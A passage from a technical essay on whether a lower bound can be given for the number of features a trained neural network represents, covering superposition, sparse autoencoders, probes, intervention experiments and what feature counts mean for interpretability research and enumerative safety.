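A related theorem in the same paper shows that a dictionary has at least as many directions as there are true features if it rebuilds the data exactly and meets similar conditions on sparsity, co-occurrence and overlap. It may have more because it splits some features. Even in this idealised case, the dictionary's size gives only an upper limit on the number of features.

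## Why no single lower bound covers all networks

None of the seven approaches gives a minimum number of features for trained networks in general. They count different things, and only some of their results are minimums:

| Approach | Quantity counted | Direction of the bound | Needed beforehand | Trained network? | Evidence of use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Directions that fit in a layer | Minimum and maximum for what could fit | Width and overlap tolerance | No | No |
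| Small networks with known features | Features the network represents | Exact count for each network | The full list of features and how often each occurs | Yes, mostly on synthetic data | Yes, in the network's own output |
| Random initialisation | Neurons shared by chance | Average over seeds | Numbers of features and neurons | Yes, on synthetic data | Yes, in the network's own output |
| Computation | Functions that neurons compute | Maximum for families of tasks, minimum for designed weights | The functions, the bits per weight and the number of active inputs | In a few small cases | In one small network |
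| Tests on language-model neurons | Concepts that activate neurons | Minimum, well below the number of neurons | A list of concepts to test | Yes | For a few concepts |
| Stored facts | Bits of invented facts | Minimum, in bits | How the facts were generated | Yes | Yes, in correct answers |
| Sparse autoencoders | Directions that rebuild activations | None: the count can be too high or too low | Number of latents and level of sparsity | Yes | For some latents |

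We want a lower bound on the number of features in a trained language model that exceeds the layer's width, with evidence that the model uses those features. No row provides all of this. AISafety.info attributes the difficulty to the training data, the number of concepts and the initial weights. All three matter, but other obstacles would remain even if we knew them.

### Width alone is not enough

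A useful lower bound has to depend on the training data. Suppose a theorem guaranteed that every trained layer of width m holds at least g(m) features. If we trained the same architecture on data in which only one feature varies, the layer would hold at most one feature, however wide it was, so g(m) could never be more than 1. The layer's packing degree would be 0, because a single feature has no other feature to overlap with.

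Training on a single feature is unrealistic, but less extreme changes to the data can also affect how many concepts can be decoded from a network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied models that predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan. Two of them had the same 1,600-dimensional architecture but were trained on different kinds of routes. In the model trained on random walks, a decoder could identify 99.6% of the map's roughly 4,500 intersections with at least 90% accuracy. In the model trained on noisy versions of the shortest routes, it could do so for only 17.1%. The count therefore falls from nearly 4,500, well above the network's width, to about 770, less than half the width.

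The same inputs can also lead to different arrangements of features if the network has to learn something different about them. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the same task with either true or shuffled labels, then measured each feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension devoted to it. With 20,000 examples and true labels, a few features in the first layer had substantial capacity and most had almost none. This pattern didn't appear with shuffled labels. Rescaling the network's output could also change the distribution of capacities considerably.

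Göring and colleagues cite a similar result from learning theory, that any useful bound on how well a network generalises must depend on the data. An architecture that generalises well on real data can also memorise random labels, and a guarantee based on architecture alone would have to cover both cases.

The bound must also account for how many features are active at once, not just the total number of features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the standard toy autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features. Networks below a critical width dropped some features, while wider networks represented all of them. The critical width grows roughly as k·ln(n/k), where k is the average number of active features and n is the total. Ignoring a constant factor, this is about 69 for 10 active features, 265 for 50 and 782 for 200. A layer of a given width might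 therefore represent all 10,000 features in one dataset but only some of them in another where more are active at once. Making some features more common than others raised the critical width further.

In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, with 50 active features, the number of represented features always exceeded the width, m. A bound of "more than m" may therefore hold for data of this kind. But they counted features by the lengths of their directions, without checking that a decoder could read each one, and the features were independent.

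### Different seeds, different counts

For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula for chance sharing predicts an average of 64 shared neurons over random starting weights. If we treat the layer as 512 places, two per neuron, and fill 256 of them at random, the number of shared neurons has a standard deviation of about 4, and around 97% of runs would have at least 57. But there is a very small chance that every feature gets its own neuron, so the only lower bound that holds for all starting weights is zero.

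A useful bound for this model therefore has to include a probability, such as "at least 57 shared neurons with 97% probability". Such a bound describes the training procedure. If we knew the features of a particular trained model, we could measure the sharing directly.

### What counts as one concept

To count features, we need a rule for deciding when two descriptions refer to the same feature. There is no agreed rule, and the count for the cat-and-car neuron fell from three features to one when a researcher noticed the V shape.

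Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether latents are the smallest units. They took the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder and trained a second autoencoder with 2,304 latents to rebuild them. It explained about 55% of their variance, using about four of its latents for each direction. Leask and colleagues concluded that many latents are combinations of simpler concepts. If so, counting all 49,152 would count many combinations as separate features. However, as Shi and colleagues point out, this test only rebuilds the directions, so it doesn't show which units the language model uses.

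The days of the week are also hard to count as features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that language models arrange them in a circle, which conflicts with the idea that every feature is a single direction. We could count seven features, one for each day, or one feature with seven values, or the two coordinates of the circle. We can't choose between these counts from the shape alone, because a toy network can produce a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. The survey also notes that evidence of a linear direction for one feature doesn't show that another has one. We therefore can't test a sample of clear cases and scale up the result.

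### The count depends on the decoder

If the activations contain the whole input, an unrestricted decoder can extract an unlimited number of concepts from them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that transformer language models map different input texts to different activations, and designed an algorithm to recover the exact text from the activations. The proof also covers models at initialisation, so an unrestricted decoder would find as many "features" before training as after.

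Restricting the decoder to linear readings doesn't give a single answer, because the count also depends on which inputs it has to handle. For a width of 4,096, ten active features and an error tolerance of one half, the coin-flip construction guarantees only 12 features if the decoder must work on every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less. For any one combination of k active features and randomly drawn directions, a width of

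m = (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ)

is enough to keep every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if there is no other noise. With a 1% chance of failure, this allows about 10²⁰ features in the same layer, with the same decoder and error tolerance.

A low average error rate can also be misleading. Li and colleagues show that a layer computing an enormous number of features can have an expected error rate below 10⁻²¹ and still compute at least one feature incorrectly on most inputs.

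Our decoder may also be weaker than the network's own. Transformers can repeat sparse decoding steps over several layers, while a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder performs only one. Vompa suggests that language models might therefore pack features more densely than these autoencoders can decode.

### Readable features that the network never uses

Many properties are readable in random networks, and the taxi study is another example. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations at each intersection and used a linear decoder to predict its latitude and longitude. The R² was 0.988 for both coordinates in the trained model, compared with 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude in an untrained copy. At an R² tolerance of ε = 0.5, latitude would therefore count as a readable feature of the untrained copy.

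*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that a probe can read a variable well from a network that devotes most of its activity to that variable, or from one with a rich mixture of features that also lets the probe extract many other variables. In a simulation, a network trained to report certain variables moved towards devoting most of its activity to them only if the training penalised its readout, but the variables were just as readable without the penalty.

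### Different dictionaries for the same activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. In a test by Leask and colleagues, 94% of the latents in one autoencoder had a match in another, but these autoencoders had only 3,072 latents each, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

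Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others on artificial data with two clusters in 100 dimensions, one for each true feature. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. Choosing the dictionary with the lowest loss would therefore give the wrong count even with unlimited data, so unlucky training runs aren't the only problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable features in networks without superposition, so interpretability alone isn't evidence of packing.

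### A lower bound with conditions attached

A lower bound is possible if we assume enough about the features. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each with variance v, and the total squared error of a decoder's readings is at most 100v. A feature with an R² below 1/2 contributes more than v/2 to the error. 200 such features would push the total above 100v, so there are fewer than 200. The decoder therefore reads more than 800 features with an R² of at least 1/2.

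More generally, if the total error is at most E, the number of features with an R² of at least 1 − ε is at least

n − E/(εv)

If the layer in the example has 200 dimensions, it has more than four readable features per dimension. The decoder must be nonlinear, because a linear one would have a total error of at least (n − m)v, or 800v.

Each assumption matters. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, so it guarantees nothing. It also fails if the variances are unequal. Suppose 900 of the features have variance v/10 and the other 100 have variance v. The total variance is 190v, and all 1,000 features could have an R² just below 1/2 with a total error of about 95v.

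The bound can be calculated without assuming that the features are independent, but interpreting it as a count of separate concepts requires that assumption. If all 1,000 features were identical, a single dimension would be enough to read every one perfectly.

### Why text has no such list

Features of text are far from independent. A text about dogs is also about animals, and a sentence entirely in French is not entirely in German. Some features are vastly more common than others, so a decoder could miss thousands of rare ones with little effect on its total error.

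A language model's training loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a small error in reading any particular list of features.

We could invent independent features by assigning 1,000 coin flips to every passage, but representing them would not help a model predict the text. The experiments with invented facts put random choices into the training text, so learning them did help, but those experiments measured stored information rather than the number of concepts.

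### Certifying a count in a trained model

Shi and colleagues propose measuring the packing degree of a trained layer after fixing the list of features, the tolerance, the decoder class and the inputs. A result above 1 would show that the layer packs the listed features. It is much harder to show that the packing degree is 1 or less, because one failed decoder doesn't rule out a better one, and the list may be incomplete.

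They also recommend repeating the test on a randomised model and hiding surface clues such as a telltale word. In their survey, published in September 2026, they found no reported packing degree for the trained networks they covered.

The taxi study, from the same month, nearly provides one. The map supplies the list of features in advance. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each intersection, and their decoder then assigned each new activation vector to the intersection with the nearest average. On new rides, the decoder chose the correct intersection 99.7% of the time.

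To convert this accuracy into an approximate feature count, we treat each intersection as a feature that is 1 when the taxi is there and 0 otherwise. A wrong guess misses one intersection and falsely reports another, so the average total squared error is about 2 × 0.003 = 0.006. The features' total variance is close to 1. If every intersection were equally common, fewer than 55 could have an R² below 1/2. That would leave more than 4,400 readable features in 1,600 dimensions, or about 2.8 per dimension. A model with only 384 dimensions had similar decoding results, which would mean almost 12 per dimension.

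The model also uses these directions. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the direction for another near the goal. For 94% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, the model then made the correct move from the new position in more than half the trials. In a sample of 200 trials, the edit worked 93% of the time, compared with 8% for random intersection directions.

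This is good evidence of packing, but under unusually easy conditions. The taxi can be at only one intersection at a time, and the decoder relies on this by always outputting exactly one. The activations also come from a part of the network where the axes aren't special, so the result isn't a count of concepts in polysemantic neurons.

Whether the intersections are 4,500 separate features is also debatable. A taxi's position could be just two features, latitude and longitude, which the model also represents accurately. Beckmann and colleagues showed that the intersection directions guide the model's moves but didn't show this for the coordinates, so counting 4,500 features currently has better support.

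*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the neurons of a "teacher" network as the list of features to look for in a narrower "student" with 2,560 neurons. About 9% of the teacher's neurons had a matching neuron in the student. Another 7% seemed to be represented without a matching neuron, under a fairly lenient test. This suggests the student represents some of the teacher's neurons along shared directions, but it doesn't show that the student represents more features than it has neurons.

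### A missing measurement or a question with no single answer

On one view, a trained model has a definite set of features that researchers haven't measured yet. Shi and colleagues report that the researchers who built the 34-million-latent autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet expected to be orders of magnitude short of the model's full set of features. This expectation makes sense only if such a set exists. With a trained network whose features had been independently established, researchers could check how many of them their methods find.

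Others doubt that a network has a single list of features to find. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an autoencoder size to suit the task if nobody can find a unique set of units. Paulo and Belrose describe an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Shi and colleagues replace the question "How many features does a model have?" with separate questions about how many it can represent, read together or compute.

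The results of Gerasimov and colleagues partly support both views. The latents that change between runs still fall in much the same lower-dimensional region, so the autoencoders are detecting something consistent about the model. But counting that region's dimensions can't demonstrate packing, because the region can't have more dimensions than the layer.

A lower bound needs only one list of features that stands up to scrutiny, even if another researcher would divide the layer's activity differently. Having several valid lists matters more for claims about the total number of features, or for comparisons between models based on different lists.

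The listed features may not be distinct, and experiments can sometimes help settle this. In the taxi model, researchers could change only the latitude and longitude in the activations, then test the edit on intersections they hadn't used to design it. If the model then made the correct moves, its 4,500 position features might be better described as two.

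## What the estimates mean for interpretability research

### How wide a dictionary should be

A lower bound on the number of features in a layer would help researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary (its set of latent directions) by showing when one is too small. If a layer held at least a million features, a dictionary of 100,000 latents couldn't give each feature its own latent.

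Even a good lower bound can't show that a dictionary is large enough, because the layer might hold far more features than the minimum. To claim that a search for a dangerous concept was exhaustive, a researcher would need an upper limit on the number of features and evidence that the dictionary contains them all.

The estimates point to very different sizes. If features are a fixed multiple of neurons, the dictionary should grow with the layer's width. But the m²/log m limit allows the number of computed features to grow almost as fast as the number of weights, so a cautious researcher might want one latent per weight. An MLP layer with an input of width d usually has 4d neurons and 8d² weights, and an autoencoder with D latents for those neurons has about 8dD weights of its own. The two rules then give:

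| Layer | Rule | Latents | Weights in the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 neurons (GPT-2 Small) | Eight latents per neuron | 24,576 | 151 million |
| 3,072 neurons (GPT-2 Small) | One latent per weight | 4.7 million | 29 billion |
| 16,384 neurons | Eight latents per neuron | 131,072 | 4.3 billion |
| 16,384 neurons | One latent per weight | 134 million | 4.4 trillion |

GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, so the larger autoencoder for one of its layers would be over 230 times the size of the whole model. It would also need more training text. Shi and colleagues report that two groups used 500 million tokens to train each autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. A feature active on one token in 100 million would occur only about five times in that much text.

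A researcher could instead keep widening the dictionary until the reconstruction stops improving. Shi and colleagues give a curve that other researchers fitted to autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

The reconstruction error is about 31% with 16,384 latents and 22% with a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, and it may come from structure that isn't made of sparse features. A plateau in the error therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has found every feature.

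Widening the dictionary can also make individual latents less reliable. In one autoencoder, a latent for words beginning with S failed to activate on "short" because a latent for that word activated instead. This fault is called absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it for the same reason that it encourages splitting. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design but one. A latent for deception could have similar gaps, and someone using it to detect deception wouldn't know which cases it missed.

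A model can also contain information that no latent captures well. On a transformer trained on chess games, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a test of whether single latents could identify properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98 on the same activations. Failing to find a concept in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Splitting up the weights instead of the activations may give a steadier count. In a 2026 experiment on a four-layer language model, described by Shi and colleagues, Bushnaq and others broke each weight matrix into simple components that each read one direction and write another. When they varied the number of available components by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. But these components are pieces of computation, not features, and the researchers also found combinations of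 supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the model's output.

### Which remedy fits which cause

If concepts share neurons because there are too few neurons, researchers can decompose the activations after training or give the network more neurons. If the sharing happened by chance, different starting weights, a different penalty or a different architecture might prevent it. Nobody has measured how much of the sharing in a trained language model comes from each cause, so any choice of remedy is partly a guess.

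Widening a network doesn't always reduce neuron sharing. The n²/(4m) estimate implies that doubling the width halves the number of neurons shared by chance. But a network that has dropped features for lack of room may use the extra width to represent them instead, as the toy autoencoder with 400 features did.

We could directly prevent features from sharing neurons by chance by initializing the network with each feature on its own neuron, but we would have to know the features beforehand. We could change the learning rate without knowing them, and doing so affected the number of single-feature neurons in some toy models.

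In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) added neurons without adding weights. They replaced each neuron with two or four smaller ones and divided its incoming weights among them, so that each input reached only one of the new neurons. They then removed the smallest weights to offset the extra outgoing connections, and continued training.

In one test, the network had to decide whether any of eight clauses was true. Each clause was the AND of four inputs, and no two clauses shared an input. The original network had eight neurons and reached 78.7% accuracy. With twice as many neurons and the same number of nonzero weights, accuracy rose to 88.7% when the weights were divided at random, and to 99.4% when each clause's inputs stayed together.

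Random division helps because two clauses interfere in a new neuron only if it receives all eight of their inputs. When each neuron is split in two, the probability of this is about 1/2⁸ for either new neuron. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of the original number. A single clause needs only four inputs to stay together, which is much more likely.

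The original network had enough neurons for its task, since one neuron can compute the AND of four inputs and there were eight neurons for eight clauses. Kong and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to a shortage of neurons, but avoidable sharing seems a more likely cause, meaning that training failed to find an arrangement with one clause per neuron. Their tests with more clauses than neurons are better evidence about scarcity. In those tests, the benefit at first grew with the number of clauses, then levelled off at about 16 clauses for eight neurons.

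The method also improved image classifiers, mostly narrow ones. A 32-neuron classifier, expanded fourfold, matched an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. On real images, dividing the weights by estimated features worked no better than dividing them at random, so the gain isn't evidence that the researchers had identified the right features. The method doesn't reduce accuracy, but the expanded network has more activations to store and runs faster only on hardware that handles sparse weights well. Kong and colleagues didn't test it on transformers.

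A much more drastic approach is to remove nearly all the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

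The researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then carries the answer to the end of the string. The circuits still performed their tasks when the researchers fixed everything else in the model at its average activation, and disabling the circuits badly harmed performance.

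*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

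Some polysemantic neurons also remained, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little sharing of neurons between concepts may be useful to the model, or that their models were still too narrow, with thousands of units per layer compared with millions in large sparse autoencoders. These explanations call for different remedies, and a count of the model's features would help researchers choose between them.

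To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. This is a promising but preliminary way to study an ordinary model without sacrificing its capability.

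### What a probe or a label can establish

Researchers should repeat a successful probe on a copy of the network with random weights to find out whether training made the property readable. In the chess study, dictionaries from the trained model scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while those from a random model scored 0.01. But probes on the random model scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because this is partly predictable from the move number and the notation.

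Researchers also need to remove such surface clues. At the first layer of the trained chess model, the reconstruction score was 0.52 when it included pieces still on their starting squares, and 0.01 when it didn't.

Researchers should also compare a labelled neuron or latent with random directions in the same layer, because people in the BERT experiment found patterns in random directions just as often as in neurons.

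Passing these controls still doesn't show that the model uses the labelled concept. Lucius Bushnaq explained why in a comment on the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), using the example of a model that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw from those numbers alone. A sparse autoencoder on the later layers might find a latent for "giraffe", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". The model would appear to pack hundreds of animals into a small space, even though it draws all of them from the same 50 numbers.

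The blogger nostalgebraist replied that language models are different because they perform a vast number of tasks, but only about one at a time. A separate set of variables for every task would need far more dimensions than the model has, so it has to reuse them. An autoencoder with limited space also can't include a latent for every animal. This is a good reason to expect packing in language models, but it doesn't show that any particular latent is one of the model's own variables.

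Comparing the model with a random network wouldn't settle the giraffe case, because a random network wouldn't have learned the 50 variables either. Sam Marks reported in the same discussion that autoencoders trained on a randomised copy of Pythia-70M mostly found latents with no obvious pattern. This shows that the trained model's latents depend on what it learned, but a "giraffe" latent could depend on learning in the same way even if the model had learned the 50 variables instead. An intervention could distinguish the two explanations. If a model that has never seen a unicorn draws one when we set the 50 variables to values that describe it, the variables explain the model's behaviour better than a list of animals does.

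Interventions can also show that a small part of the activation affects the model's answers most. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that divided a language model's representation of a concept into two parts, one of which typically contained only 6–7% of the variance. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of another concept's representation brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the rest did so in only 5%.

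These experiments need controls too, because a large edit can damage the model. When researchers used autoencoder latents to remove concepts from image generators, 43–61% of the images had visible faults, compared with 1–2% of unedited images. Researchers should therefore compare each edit with a random one of the same size and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

Researchers should repeat both training and evaluation with several seeds. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), tested a standard set of scores for sparse autoencoders and advised against using two of them. Some scores varied considerably between repeated evaluations of the same autoencoder. A rule of thumb from this audit is that two single-run scores should differ by about four standard deviations before we conclude that one autoencoder is better.

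### Whether the work needs a count

The strongest reason to want a count is enumerative safety, the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking that none of them is dangerous. It is appealing because people wouldn't have to guess in advance what to look for. But if a model had a million features, a list that was 99.9% complete would still omit 1,000 of them, and we couldn't calculate how complete the list was without knowing the total.

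This goal seemed closer in 2023, after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. AISafety.info quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of *Zoom In*, as saying that superposition was "now primarily an engineering problem". Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* similarly called engineering the main obstacle to interpreting large language models. It also described the number of features as a "knob" researchers can turn to see the model in more or less detail, so this optimism didn't depend on there being one correct count.

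Greenblatt was more sceptical. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptics argued that an explanation of a large model needs to account for about 99% of its performance. By their rough calculation, a model that kept less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would be only about as good as GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore account for nearly all of GPT-4's performance and still leave out the abilities that make it dangerous.

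The reply was that those abilities may depend on a few crucial steps, which researchers could explain without explaining everything else. Crude methods of removing parts of a model might also account for some of the missing performance. This is a good defence of partial explanations but not of enumerative safety, a goal that even a participant who defended the field was pessimistic about.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that much work on sparse autoencoders assumes every feature has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If a feature's meaning instead depends on how the rest of the model uses it, we could list every feature and still not know which ones were dangerous.

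Autoencoders have since become much larger, but the scientific questions remain. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 report in which Olah and others at Anthropic studied the connections between features. When the features' directions overlap, a measured connection mixes the model's real computation with interference, and in one language model the two were similar in size. In another Anthropic report from that year, the researchers judged that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

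Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended choosing measurable tasks that stand in for real safety problems. It also recommended starting with simple methods, such as prompting and probing, and turning to more complex ones only when these fail. In an interview earlier that year, Wiblin said Nanda's view had changed from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

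There is good evidence that tools that find only some of a model's features can be useful, even without knowing how many others it has. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from text in which gender always matched profession. A person then read the descriptions of 67 latents that affected the classifier and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random latents made no difference.

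Sparse autoencoders aren't always the best tool, though. In a comparison of ways to make a model write about a chosen concept, prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 and autoencoder latents scored 0.165. Later work narrowed the gap considerably by choosing the latents more carefully, but prompting still did better. *SAE vs. RepE* quotes a critic who went further and called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

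*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that judging research by such comparisons favours whatever beats simple methods on a task, even if it adds nothing to our understanding. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* made the related point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. These are reasons to keep funding ambitious work, but they don't show that a complete list of features is achievable.

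Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. They accept that other methods may be better for detecting or changing a concept researchers already know. An incomplete dictionary is enough to find unexpected concepts, but it can't establish that a dangerous concept is absent.
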